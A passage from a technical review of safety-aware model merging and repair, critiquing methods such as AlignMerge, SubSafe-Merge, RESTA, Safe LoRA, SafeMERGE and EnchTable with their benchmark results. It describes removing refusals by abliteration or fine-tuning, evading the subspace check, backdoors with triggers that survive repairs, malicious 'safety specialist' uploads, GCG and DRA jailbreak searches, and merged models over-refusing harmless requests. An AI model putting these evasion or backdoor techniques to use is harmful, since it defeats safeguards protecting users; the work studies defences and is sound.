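| Maths model alone | 42.0% | 79.0% | – |
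| Coding model alone | 61.3% | – | 33.6% |
| Chat + coding, LED-Merging | 14.8% | – | 47.2% |
| Chat + maths, LED-Merging | 21.0% | 49.9% | – |
| All three, task arithmetic | 32.0% | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| All three, TIES | 41.3% | 53.0% | 50.2% |
| All three, Model Stock | 23.3% | 52.9% | 47.8% |
| All three, LED-Merging | 20.8% | 52.4% | 44.6% |

The coding result is mostly good. The merge complied with fewer harmful requests than either parent. It beat the coding model on MBPP but scored lower on a second coding test, HumanEvalPack (37.8% against 42.7%). (The chat model's 1.0% on coding is so low that it probably reflects the format of its answers.)

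The maths result is poor. Ma, Liu and colleagues claim to preserve 95% of utility and give the 52.4% on GSM8K as an example, but that is only about two-thirds of the maths model's 79.0%. The chat model scored 81.1%, so a user who wanted a safe model for school maths would have done better to use it unmerged. On MATH, a harder test, the merged chat and maths model scored 16.1%, below both the maths model (36.7%) and the chat model (24.6%). The other merge rules lost a similar amount or more, so merging these particular models may be the problem. In the merge of all three models, Model Stock came within 3 points of LED-Merging on HarmBench and was slightly better at both skills, but it was much less safe when only the chat and maths models were merged (36.0% against 21.0%).

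On Mistral-7B, the ASR fell to 16.0%, far below that of either parent. The merged model scored 50.3% on GSM8K, almost the same as the chat model's 50.2% and well below the maths specialist's 75.4%, so it had lost most of the maths skill that the merge was meant to add. The merged model is so much safer than both parents that it may be refusing more requests of all kinds, but the main comparison doesn't measure refusals of harmless ones.

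### Penalising movement away from the aligned model

AlignMerge, by Roy and colleagues, starts from an aligned chat model and limits how far a merge can move it in the directions that matter for alignment. Write δ for the difference between the merged model and the aligned one, and τₖ for the task vector of expert *k*. The method chooses δ to minimise

$$\sum_k \lambda_k \lVert \delta - \tau_k \rVert_G^2 \;+\; \lambda_{\text{align}} \lVert P_A\,\delta \rVert_{F_A}^2 \;+\; \lambda_{\text{bud}}\big[\max\{0,\ A_{\min} - A(\theta_{\text{aligned}} + \delta)\}\big]^2$$

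The first term pulls the merged model toward the experts. It measures squared distance as ‖v‖²_G = vᵀGv, where *G* is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the model's output probabilities change with a step in each direction. In a two-direction example from Roy and colleagues, *G* has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, so a step of length 1 gives ‖v‖²_G = 9 in the first direction and 1 in the second.

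The Fisher matrix *G* affects the solution only when the method has to trade closeness to the experts against safety. Every expert's distance uses the same matrix and the coefficients add up to 1, so without the two safety terms, setting the derivative to zero gives *G*(δ − Σλₖτₖ) = 0. If *G* is invertible, the solution is then the ordinary weighted average of the task vectors.

The second term makes that trade. P_A picks out the part of δ that lies in an alignment subspace, and F_A is a Fisher matrix computed for alignment. Suppose the first direction in the example is the alignment-critical one, a single expert's task vector is (1, 1), F_A is also 9 in the first direction, and λ_align is 2. The method then minimises

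$$9(\delta_1 - 1)^2 + (\delta_2 - 1)^2 + 18\,\delta_1^2$$

and the answer is δ₁ = 1/3 and δ₂ = 1. The merge takes all of the expert's harmless change and a third of the dangerous one. Increasing λ_align shrinks the dangerous part further, and it would vanish only in the limit.

The third term penalises merges whose alignment score, *A*, falls below a minimum, A_min, such as 90% of the aligned model's own score. The penalty grows with the square of the shortfall. Roy and colleagues criticise earlier safety-aware rules for offering no guarantee, but a soft penalty doesn't give one either. If the other terms favour the experts strongly enough, the merge with the lowest total loss can still score below A_min.

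The score is the Alignment Quality Index (AQI), which is calculated from the model's internal activations rather than its answers. It uses activations from the middle and later layers on prompts labelled safe or unsafe, and measures how compact the two clusters are and how far apart. A model therefore can't score well just by wording its answers acceptably. But it could keep the clusters distinct and still comply with harmful requests, which is a real possibility when someone has removed only the refusal behaviour.

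The method needs more than LED-Merging does. Whoever merges the models needs labelled prompts for the AQI and data for estimating both Fisher matrices. A full Fisher matrix for 8 billion weights would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so any practical version has to approximate it.

Roy and colleagues tested AlignMerge on five model families (Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen 2, Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2). They report that it achieved better AQI, lower toxicity and better alignment ratings from a language-model judge than Fisher-weighted averaging, TIES and two safety-aware rules, and that it matched or exceeded the best expert on ordinary tasks. The toxicity and judge results are more informative than the AQI scores, because AQI is part of what the method optimises. Removing the second term made the merged models drift much further in the alignment subspace, and removing the third let them exceed the budget. These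 ablations confirm that each term has its intended effect, but they don't show that those effects are the right ones to aim for.

Roy and colleagues compare AlignMerge with other merge rules, including one they call MergeAlign and attribute to Hammoud and colleagues. But MergeAlign is the name of Thakkar and colleagues' method, so it isn't clear which of the two methods AlignMerge outperformed.

### Projecting out the part that removes refusals

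Someone merging models could also delete the dangerous part of a task vector. SubSafe-Merge, from Ma, Shi and colleagues, does this without any data. It compares a chat model with an abliterated version that is already public to find where in the weights the refusals were.

The first step computes a safety vector, the aligned model's weights minus the abliterated model's:

$$\tau_{\text{safe}} = \theta_{\text{base}} - \theta_{\text{abliterated}}$$

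For each weight matrix, singular value decomposition then ranks the patterns in this difference by strength. The *k* strongest output directions, which form the columns of a matrix *U*, span the safety subspace for that layer. Ma, Shi and colleagues used *k* = 8, but got the same result on Qwen with *k* = 1. In the five models they profiled, the strongest pattern was between 69 and 96 times as strong as the second, so the subspace is close to a single line.

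The next step measures how much of a contributed task vector lies in the subspace. The overlap is a share of squared length:

$$\text{overlap}(\tau) = \frac{\lVert UU^\top \tau \rVert^2}{\lVert \tau \rVert^2}$$

In two dimensions, if the subspace is the first axis and the task vector is (3, 4), the overlap is 9/25, or 0.36. Finally, the merge removes that part and keeps the rest:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(I - UU^\top)\, f(\tau_i)$$

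The example vector becomes (0, 4). AlignMerge's second term would have the same effect if its penalty were infinitely large. Both methods ignore the sign of the change, so they would also block a contribution that strengthened refusals along the same directions.

The overlaps appear to distinguish an uncensored model from fine-tunes for particular subjects. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tunes for maths, coding, medicine, finance and law all had overlaps of 0.0011 or 0.0012, while an uncensored model had 0.993. The figures for the maths and uncensored models were nearly the same on Llama and Mistral.

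The overlaps of 0.001 and 0.99 are both less informative than they seem. A subspace of 8 directions in a layer 4,096 wide would contain about 8/4,096, or 0.002, of a random vector's squared length, so an overlap of 0.001 means only that the skill has no particular relation to the subspace. Ma, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.99 is partly true by construction, because the uncensored model came from the same abliteration recipe as the model that defined the subspace. On Llama and Mistral, the safety vector's top eight directions hold 99.2% of its squared length. The uncensored models' overlap there is also 0.992, so by this test they look like the safety vector with its sign reversed.

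The table shows the results of merging the uncensored model using task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.6. For the jailbreak search, Ma, Shi and colleagues used GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to find a string of tokens that, when added to a request, makes the model comply. They ran GCG on 50 requests and the static test on 400.

| Model | Static ASR | ASR under jailbreak search | GSM8K |
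|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, aligned original | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Qwen, plain merge | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Qwen, SubSafe-Merge | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Llama, aligned original | 0.17 | 0.22 | – |
| Llama, plain merge | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Llama, SubSafe-Merge | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Mistral, aligned original | 0.48 | 0.50 | – |
| Mistral, plain merge | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Mistral, SubSafe-Merge | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

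In every case the static ASR returned to roughly the aligned model's level. Using less of the uncensored model was less effective, and a plain Qwen merge at a coefficient of 0.2 still had a static ASR of about 0.26. Dropping whole layers that lie mostly in the subspace, following *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera et al., 2025), gave the same static result as projection.

The unchanged maths score is weaker evidence than it appears, because the uncensored model contributed no new skill for the projection to remove. The projection deleted 99% of the squared length of the uncensored model's task vector, so the repaired model is almost the aligned original and should do the same maths. The low overlaps suggest that a real skill would also survive the projection. Merging the uncensored model and the maths adapter together, with and without the projection, would test that directly.

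The same reasoning makes the results of the jailbreak search hard to interpret. Ma, Shi and colleagues attribute the failure on Mistral to the base model, which was already fragile, and say that a merge can't be more robust than its base. But the search succeeded on 50% of requests before the merge and 66% after the repair, so the original's weakness doesn't explain the increase. Either the small remainder of the task vector still does some harm, or 50 requests are too few to measure the change reliably. The second explanation is plausible because the increase is eight requests, and Qwen's result moved by six in the other direction. Qwen's apparent gain also disappeared under another attack, which puts requests into stock jailbreak templates. About three-quarters of those requests succeeded against both the original and the repaired model.

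### Unsafe models outside the subspace

SubSafe-Merge detects only changes that resemble the one it learned from, but people can remove refusals in other ways. Ma, Shi and colleagues merged other models into Qwen to find out how much this matters. To their credit, they fully reported the results, which were bad for the method.

| Contributed model | Overlap | Static ASR alone | After plain merge | After SubSafe-Merge |
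|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abliterated, same recipe | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Abliterated, different recipe | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Uncensored by ordinary fine-tuning | 0.001 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

The last model is a false negative. Its developer had trained it on examples and preferences until it stopped refusing. It complied with 63% of harmful requests, but its overlap matched that of a maths adapter, and the projection barely reduced its harm. In the jailbreak search, the ASR was 0.62 after the plain merge and 0.60 after the repair. Its task vector was only 12% as long as the safety vector. Evidently, a small weight change in an unrelated direction can do as much damage as a large one along the refusal direction.

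SubSafe-Merge can also miss safety damage from benign fine-tunes. Merging an adapter trained on general instructions, which had an overlap of 0.034, raised Qwen's static attack success rate from 0.20 to 0.28. With SubSafe-Merge, the rate was 0.29.

In a survey of six public models with "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names, five complied with 42% to 68% of harmful requests, and their overlaps ranged from 0.001 to 0.99. The sixth, an abliterated model with an overlap of 0.003, complied with only 21%, about the same as the aligned original. A second version by the same author had an overlap of 0.32 and complied with 68%. No overlap threshold would separate the sixth model from the five dangerous ones.

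A short static test of each model before merging would have caught all five. Ma, Shi and colleagues concede that direct testing is more sensitive, but say that the overlap needs no prompts and comes with a repair. Those advantages matter to a hub screening many thousands of uploads for the most common recipes, but someone merging three models has little reason to rely on the overlap. A malicious contributor could presumably also keep a task vector out of a subspace that anyone can compute from public files.

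Combining several safety subspaces, each from a different recipe, might extend coverage. The fine-tuned model would be the hardest to cover, because fine-tuning on different data could remove refusals in different directions, and a subspace large enough to include all those directions might also remove skills.

### When the merge refuses too much

A merge rule that protects refusals can leave a model refusing too much. A model that refuses to answer nurses' questions about overdoses is not a good medical assistant, even if its attack success rate (ASR) is low. Choudhary and colleagues merged two models that represent different aspects of safety to test whether the merged model would retain both aspects.

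Choudhary and colleagues made both models by fine-tuning all the weights of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small chat model. They trained one to grade medical prompts on a scale of harm from 0 to 3, using the CARES benchmark, and the other to refuse jailbreaks, using the WildJailbreak dataset. They then merged the two with equal coefficients, using four rules. One of these, SLERP, interpolates between models along an arc instead of a straight line.

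| Model | Harm graded correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading model | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal model | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE, then TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

All the merges preserved refusal but lost grading. The merged models also refused 19% to 27% of harmless requests, compared with 7% for the original chat model. The refusal model refused 26% of them before the merge, so the excess came from its training. The last merge in the table would have ranked first on a test that counted only jailbreaks, although it refused more harmless requests than any other model there.

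The grading scores don't quite establish Choudhary and colleagues' conclusion that refusal overwrites the recognition of harm. Random guessing among four grades would score about 25%, so the merged models' lower scores reflect missing grades more than wrong ones. The original chat model scored 0.3%, which must be partly because it hadn't been taught the required answer format. A merged model might still recognise internally that one prompt is more harmful than another but refuse to grade either. Measuring how well its activations separate prompts by harm, much as the AQI does, would help to settle this.

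They attribute the collapse to the difference in size between the task vectors. The two vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.011, so they didn't oppose each other. But the refusal vector was four to five times as long in each layer, probably because WildJailbreak supplied about 262,000 training examples, compared with about 9,000 from CARES. This difference in length especially affects TIES, which resolves sign conflicts in favour of the larger change. The refusal model had the larger change in 73.5% of these conflicts.

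To check the explanation, Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal model on only 9,000 examples and repeated the merges. Grading accuracy should have recovered if training-set size fully explained the loss, but it stayed at 10.5% with plain averaging and SLERP and at 0.4% with TIES. With DARE followed by TIES it rose to 20.0%, still below chance, while refusals of jailbreaks fell to 29.2%, practically the same as in the original chat model. The retrained refusal model was also weaker before merging, refusing 77.0% of jailbreaks instead of 88.0%, so the experiment changed both the training-set size and the strength of the refusal model.

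Size therefore seems to be part of the explanation, but perhaps not the main part. Choudhary and colleagues suggest scaling the two vectors to equal length before merging them. A simpler control would be to add the grading vector to the original model at half strength, without the refusal vector. If grading still failed, the cause would be dilution rather than overwriting by the refusal vector.

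## Restoring refusals in a finished model

People sometimes need to repair an unsafe model they can't easily rebuild. They may have downloaded a merged model without the models it was made from, or discovered after a long fine-tune that their model no longer refuses anything. Repeating the alignment training takes data and compute, so researchers have looked for repairs that need less of both. Most of these use the arithmetic of merging, either adding refusals back as another task vector or blending in parts of a safer model.

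### Adding a safety vector

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, proposed the simplest repair, RESTA (restoring safety through task arithmetic). They assume that fine-tuning an aligned model adds a useful change and also subtracts some amount λ of the safety vector, the difference between an aligned model and an unaligned counterpart. The repair adds a multiple γ of that vector back:

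$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \underbrace{\theta_{\text{aligned}} + \delta_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\delta_{\text{safe}}}_{\text{damaged model}} + \gamma\,\delta_{\text{safe}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} + \delta_{\text{task}} - (\lambda - \gamma)\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$$

The damage cancels when γ equals λ, but nobody knows λ, so whoever repairs the model has to choose γ by testing. In the toy refusal score used earlier, an aligned model scores 1.0, and a model that scores below 0.6 complies with harmful requests. If fine-tuning removed 0.7, the model scores 0.3. A γ of 0.2 raises the score to 0.5, and the model still complies. A γ of 0.5 raises it to 0.8, and the model refuses again. A γ of 1.2 raises it to 1.5, and the model may start refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. A real safety vector also contains changes unrelated to refusals, and a larger γ adds more of them.

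Bhardwaj and colleagues made a safety vector by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers and subtracting the result from the original. The more obvious method, subtracting the raw base model from the chat model, would also capture everything that makes the chat model helpful. They then fine-tuned the original chat model on harmless data for five purposes (Chinese, Hindi and English instructions, coding and maths) and repaired each version with γ = 0.5. The table gives the average static attack success rate (ASR), with GPT-4 as the judge.

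| Test and type of fine-tuning | Original model | After fine-tuning | After RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA, LoRA | 2.2% | 33.6% | 13.2% |
| CatQA, all weights | 2.2% | 22.2% | 4.7% |
| HarmfulQA, LoRA | 1.5% | 18.2% | 5.9% |
| HarmfulQA, all weights | 1.5% | 10.6% | 1.5% |

The 100 questions used to build the safety vector came from CatQA, so HarmfulQA, which covers other topics, is the fairer test. The repair lowered task scores only slightly, by a relative average of 2.4% in models fine-tuned with LoRA and 0.5% in fully fine-tuned models.

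A γ of 0.5 was probably too small for the LoRA models, which still complied with about six times as many CatQA questions as the original chat model. When Bhardwaj and colleagues varied γ for a Chinese fine-tune, safety kept improving up to about γ = 1, with little loss of skill. The repair worked less well outside English. On a Chinese translation of CatQA, it cut the LoRA models' average ASR only from 55.1% to 37.8%, compared with 15.3% for the original.

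### Finding the layers that need repair

RESTA changes every layer that the safety vector covers, including layers where fine-tuning did no harm. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, try to change only the damaged ones. For each weight matrix, they subtract an unaligned model from an aligned one to get *V*, normally using a developer's raw base and chat models. They then compare the fine-tuning update ΔW with a transformed copy of itself:

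$$C = \frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V\rVert_F}, \qquad \rho = \cos(\Delta W,\ C\,\Delta W)$$

Multiplying by *C* emphasises the directions in which alignment training changed the weights most. A ρ close to 1 means that the multiplication barely changes the update's direction. If ρ falls below a threshold τ, Safe LoRA treats the update as dangerous and replaces ΔW with CΔW.

For example, suppose alignment changed a matrix with strength 3 along one axis and 1 along another. *C* then scales the two axes in the ratio 9 to 1. It turns an update of (1, 1) toward (9, 1), which gives a ρ of 0.78. An update of (1, 3) turns toward (9, 3), which gives a ρ of 0.60. With a threshold of 0.7, only the second update needs repair.

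*C* isn't a projection, although Hsu and colleagues call this replacement one. The scaling factors of *C* add up to ‖V‖_F, so in a matrix 4,096 wide their average is ‖V‖_F/4,096. Even if ‖V‖_F were 40, the average factor would be about 0.01. Safe LoRA may therefore nearly delete the update in a flagged matrix. The exact projection that *C* approximates has the opposite problem, because it leaves every update unchanged if *V* is square and invertible.

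Deleting a few updates can still be a good repair. Hsu and colleagues tested Safe LoRA on a Llama-2-7B-Chat model fine-tuned only on 100 harmful examples. After the repair, GPT-4 gave the model's answers an average harm score of 1.055 on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5. This fine-tune had taught the model no useful skill for the repair to preserve. In a harder test, they mixed the same 100 examples with 1,000 ordinary dialogue summaries, and they report that Safe LoRA reduced the harm while preserving the summarising skill. Safe LoRA needed to change about 11% of the layers in Llama 2 and up to 35% in Llama 3.

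### SafeMERGE

Djuhera and colleagues keep the cosine test but change what happens to a flagged layer. SafeMERGE blends it with the same layer of a safe model:

$$\Delta W_{\text{merged}} = \begin{cases}\alpha\,\Delta W_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_{\text{safe}} & \text{if } \rho < \tau\\ \Delta W_{\text{fine-tuned}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With α = 0.8, a weight that fine-tuning raised by 0.010 and safety training lowered by 0.005 ends up 0.007 higher.

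The safe model is the original chat model with a LoRA adapter trained on harmful prompts paired with safe answers. Djuhera and colleagues trained versions on 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 public examples and kept the safest. The adapter can be reused for every later fine-tune of the same chat model, and merging needs no training or GPU.

They tested four chat models, each fine-tuned with LoRA on school maths (GSM8K) and on medical research questions (PubMedQA). The best threshold was 0.65 for Qwen 2, 0.7 for Llama 2 and 0.75 for Llama 3.1. These thresholds flagged 28 or 29 of the 64 adapted matrices in the Llama models and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models. Each cell of the table gives the static ASR on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, as judged by Llama Guard 3, followed by the GSM8K score.

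| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on maths | RESTA | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5.0% / 22.7 | 27.8% / 27.4 | 7.5% / 24.9 | 10.2% / 26.2 | 7.5% / 27.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.3% / 73.8 | 28.3% / 78.2 | 11.9% / 74.2 | 15.1% / 77.9 | 8.8% / 78.5 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 18.2% / 58.4 | 25.3% / 70.1 | 18.8% / 60.7 | 22.3% / 74.4 | 8.2% / 72.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.2% / 54.6 | 22.1% / 77.0 | 18.3% / 56.3 | 19.4% / 78.1 | 10.1% / 78.4 |

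SafeMERGE kept nearly all of the maths skill and left three of the four models safer than they were before fine-tuning. That is possible because the safe adapter adds refusals the original chat model never had. Llama 2, the safest model to begin with, didn't fully recover. The results on PubMedQA were similar, and every SafeMERGE model scored within two points of its unrepaired version. A second judge, ShieldGemma, gave slightly lower rates in the same order.

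RESTA did much worse here than in its own paper. It removed almost all of Qwen 2.5's gain in maths and still left the model less safe than the original. But Djuhera and colleagues couldn't obtain the harmful data used to build RESTA's original safety vector, so they built a different one from other datasets. The quality of the safety vector evidently matters a great deal.

It is less clear that the cosine test explains SafeMERGE's success. When Djuhera and colleagues instead selected layers by how far fine-tuning had moved them, Llama 3.1 had an ASR of 17.4% and a maths score of only 42.1. But they also found that repairing just eight matrices substantially reduced harm in every model, so the choice of matrix may not matter much. Choosing the same number of matrices at random would be a better control. Djuhera and colleagues also tuned the thresholds on the test data, as earlier studies had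 done. When they used separate data for tuning and testing on Llama 3.1, the threshold was about 0.7 and the results were similar.

The test also has a blind spot that matters for merging. Djuhera and colleagues write that it catches updates that are orthogonal or opposed to the safety direction. It can't catch opposed ones, because

$$\langle \Delta W,\ C\,\Delta W\rangle = \frac{\lVert V^\top \Delta W\rVert_F^2}{\lVert V\rVert_F} \ge 0$$

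so ρ is never negative, and reversing the sign of an update leaves it unchanged. In the example above, (−1, −1) scores the same 0.78 as (1, 1). Merging a chat model back toward its base adds a negative multiple of *V*, and that merge gets exactly the same score as one that strengthens alignment by the same amount.

SubSafe-Merge removes whatever lies in the safety subspace, whereas Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE treat updates as suspect when they lie mostly outside it. These opposite assumptions can both be useful, because abliteration reverses the safety vector almost exactly, while ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals through unrelated directions. A defender who doesn't know how a model was damaged can't rely on either test alone.

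### Why TIES is a poor way to add refusals

Djuhera and colleagues also tried blending the flagged layers with TIES instead of a weighted average. This worked for the Llama 2 maths fine-tune, cutting its ASR on DirectHarm to 5.8% while preserving its maths skill. On the other three models, TIES was less safe than the weighted average in all 12 comparisons (two fine-tunes of each model, each tested on two sets of harmful requests, DirectHarm and HexPhi). Across all four models, the TIES version was less safe than the original chat model in 14 of 16 comparisons. The Qwen 2 medical fine-tune had a slightly higher ASR on HexPhi after TIES (13.8%) than with no repair (13.2%).

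Djuhera and colleagues suggest that TIES may reinforce harmful directions. A simpler explanation is that TIES discarded much of both updates, since most of these models also lost their new skill. For example, Qwen 2.5's maths score fell to 56.7, close to its original 54.6.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EnchTable*, found a similar problem when they used TIES as a baseline for adding safety to three specialist models built on Llama 3. TIES raised the static ASR of the coding model from 80.2% to 88.2%, of the maths model from 47.1% to 85.3%, and of the medical model from 8.3% to 54.7%. On a Mistral model, however, it lowered the ASR from 64.8% to 9.4%, but also reduced coding performance by 7 points. These results don't rule out TIES for every model, but they are a good reason to try a plain weighted sum first.

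### Scaling the correction to the task

RESTA used the same γ for every fine-tune, although some fine-tunes change the weights far more than others. EnchTable, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, sets the strength of the correction from the length of the task vector:

$$\theta_i^{*} = \theta_i + \beta\,\frac{\lVert \tau\rVert}{\lVert \delta_{\text{safe}}\rVert}\; e^{-s_i}\,\delta_{\text{safe},i}$$

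Here τ is the specialist's task vector, *i* numbers the layers, and β is 0.1 by default. If the task vector has length 20 and the safety vector has length 4, the method halves the safety vector to make it a tenth as long as the task vector. *s*ᵢ measures how much the strongest patterns of the two vectors overlap in layer *i*. A layer with no overlap gets the full correction, and one with *s*ᵢ = 1 gets 37% of it.

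The safety vector comes from fine-tuning an aligned model on 1,000 harmful answers, much as in RESTA. But Wu and colleagues train a linear approximation of the model, in which the output changes in proportion to the change in weights. Earlier research suggested that task vectors learned this way interfere less when added together. For the coding model, the static ASR was 2.9% with both the linear approximation and the scaling, but 63.7% without the approximation and 80.6% without the scaling.

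The table compares the repairs on the three Llama 3 specialists. Each cell gives the average static ASR over four sets of harmful requests, then the score on the model's own task.

| Repair | Coding | Maths | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2% / 67.4 | 47.1% / 59.7 | 8.3% / 73.7 |
| RESTA | 2.0% / 61.6 | 4.2% / 44.3 | 23.3% / 61.7 |
| Safe LoRA | 4.8% / 53.7 | 57.6% / 3.0 | 4.8% / 56.9 |
| EnchTable, attention layers | 2.9% / 63.2 | 0.9% / 57.8 | 0.3% / 70.1 |
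| EnchTable, middle feed-forward layers | 1.9% / 64.4 | 0.6% / 59.6 | 0.2% / 73.8 |

EnchTable is clearly the best method overall. RESTA nearly tripled the medical model's ASR, and Safe LoRA made the maths model unusable. That comparison puts Safe LoRA at a disadvantage, because it was designed for LoRA updates. On a coding model that Wu and colleagues had fine-tuned with LoRA, Safe LoRA cut the ASR from 27.3% to 2.7%, while EnchTable cut it to 5.1% and preserved about one point more of the model's coding performance.

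Wu and colleagues also measured the effect of too strong a correction. As they raised β, the coding model's ASR fell until β reached about 0.12 and then rose again, while its coding score fell throughout. The ASR was below that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their safety standard, only for β between 0.10 and 0.14. In the toy example, too large a correction causes excessive refusal, but here it brought back harmful answers, perhaps because a large enough change to the weights damages the model's ability to refuse along with its other abilities. The default of 0.1 is at the edge of this narrow range, so anyone using the method on a new model should test several values.

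Neither Djuhera and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues count refusals of harmless requests, so their utility results don't rule out excessive refusal.

Unlike the SafeMERGE study, the EnchTable study tests jailbreaks. Nine of the attacks are static. They either rewrite each request once, for example in slang or as role play, or add one example of a harmful answer. EnchTable kept the attack success rate below 10% for slang, role play and misspellings. It did worse against misrepresentation, a persuasion technique, where the coding and maths models still complied with 25% to 45% of requests. The unrepaired models complied with over 80%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with about 60%.

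The tenth attack, DRA, is a jailbreak search that disguises a harmful request and revises it for up to 20 rounds. EnchTable's ASR was close to zero, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the aligned model already resisted DRA well and the scoring was lenient. An answer counted as a failed attack if it contained any phrase from a list that includes "However", "do not" and "illegal", and many harmful answers contain at least one of these.

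### Repairs that are merges

Two other methods combine the specialist directly with an aligned model. MergeAlign, by Thakkar and colleagues, interpolates between a specialist's task vector and a chat model's. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) presents it as a remedy for specialists that never had safety training or lost it in later tuning, and reports that the merged model matches the chat model on general safety tests and loses very little specialist skill.

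That is a better result than Hu and colleagues' experiments would suggest, since Gemma lost its entire ToxiGen gain when they halved its instruction-tuned vector. Djuhera and colleagues tested a similar repair, which adds a share of the chat model to the fine-tuned one. It reduced the ASR on DirectHarm from 28.3% to 13.5% for Llama 3.1 and lowered the maths score by about a point, but for Qwen 2.5 it reduced the ASR only from 22.1% to 17.7% and lowered the maths score by 11 points. This kind of repair also can't give a model more refusals than the chat model has, which is a serious limit if the chat model is as weakly aligned as Mistral-7B-Instruct.

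Yi, Zheng and colleagues, in *A Safety Realignment Framework via Subspace-Oriented Model Fusion for Large Language Models* (2024), first look inside each task vector for the weights that matter for safety. They apply a mask $M$ to separate those weights from the ones that carry the new skill, and then add the masked task vectors to the original aligned model:

$$\theta_{\text{realigned}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} + \text{Fusion}(\delta_1 \odot M,\ \dots,\ \delta_N \odot M)$$

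The mask can be all-or-nothing or scale each weight by a fraction, and the fusion can use task arithmetic or TIES. With one task vector, the method repairs a single fine-tune. With several, it performs a safety-aware merge, which makes it the closest of these methods to what someone merging models needs. But it requires the separate task vectors, so someone who has only the finished merge can't use it.

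### From fine-tuned models to merged ones

Most of the evidence for these repairs comes from single models that honest fine-tuning had damaged.

| Method | Models repaired | Source of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| RESTA | Fine-tunes of one chat model | Accidental |
| Safe LoRA | LoRA fine-tunes of two chat models | Accidental and deliberate |
| SafeMERGE | LoRA fine-tunes of four chat models | Accidental |
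| EnchTable | Public specialists and one LoRA fine-tune | Accidental, or alignment never present |
| MergeAlign | Specialists, merged with a chat model as the repair | Accidental, or alignment never present |
| Subspace-oriented fusion | One or more fine-tunes, merged with their aligned original | Accidental |

A merged model can be harder to repair because the damage depends on the coefficients. If model *i* subtracts λᵢ of the safety vector and enters the merge with coefficient *c*ᵢ, the total damage is

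$$\lambda_{\text{merged}} = \sum_i c_i\,\lambda_i$$

If three models remove 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, merging them with coefficients of 0.5 removes 0.6 in total. With coefficients of 0.8, the merge removes 0.96, so a γ that repaired the first merge would be too small for the second. Whoever repairs a merge needs to choose γ again each time the recipe changes.

The closest test on merges is Ma, Shi and colleagues' layer-dropping variant of SafeMERGE, which repaired the damage from an abliterated model. The merge with a model uncensored by ordinary fine-tuning was harder, because projection removed almost nothing. RESTA and EnchTable might work on that merge, since they push the model toward refusing whatever caused the damage and don't need to locate it. Adding a safety vector to it at several strengths would be a useful experiment and need little compute.

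### Why a repaired model may still have a backdoor

The figures above don't measure resistance to backdoors, because the tests behind them contain no triggers. In the toy example, suppose a merge has lowered the refusal score for plain harmful requests to 0.5, and a trigger lowers it by another 0.9, to −0.4. The model complies in both cases. Adding a safety vector with γ = 0.5 raises the scores to 1.0 without the trigger and 0.1 with it. A static test would show a complete recovery, but the trigger would still work. Blocking it would take a γ of at least 1.0, which would raise the score for plain requests to 1.5 and risk excessive refusal.

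A static test is even less informative if the backdoored model never complied with plain requests. The Qwen merges that contained the dormant SMOKE model refused every plain request, so they would score perfectly on those requests before and after any repair, whether or not the repair affected the backdoor.

The repairs also leave most of a backdoor's weights in place. RESTA and EnchTable remove nothing from the damaged model. SafeMERGE leaves unflagged layers unchanged, and with its usual settings it keeps 70% to 80% of the fine-tuning update in the flagged ones. Such a repair could still disrupt a fragile backdoor, but only a test with the trigger would show whether it had.

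Chen and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on their dormant Qwen model, using safety training instead of a safety vector. The training activated the backdoor, but the model still refused plain requests, so a static test would have shown no change. Researchers could test the other repairs by applying them to merges with a known backdoor and measuring the attack success rate with and without the trigger.

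A repair can introduce a backdoor. SafeMERGE needs a safe model, and the attacker in Chen and colleagues' scenario advertises the malicious upload as a safety specialist. The upload improved a merge's safety score on HarmBench, so it would look like a good choice. Anyone repairing a model can avoid this risk by training the safe adapter or making the safety vector themselves from a developer's official release, which takes at most a few thousand public examples.

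## Testing the merged model

Anyone who merges or repairs a model has to test the result, even if every component has passed its own tests. Ding's colluding adapters were safe individually but harmful when combined. Merging can also cause problems when no component is malicious. The merges that Choudhary and colleagues made had mostly lost the ability to grade harm.

Inspecting the merged weights would not have revealed that loss. Choudhary and colleagues switched off attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens, to find which of the 104 each model needed. The merged models still needed 49% to 65% of the heads the grading model needed, so the loss showed up only when someone asked the models for grades.

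### SkillSafe-Bench

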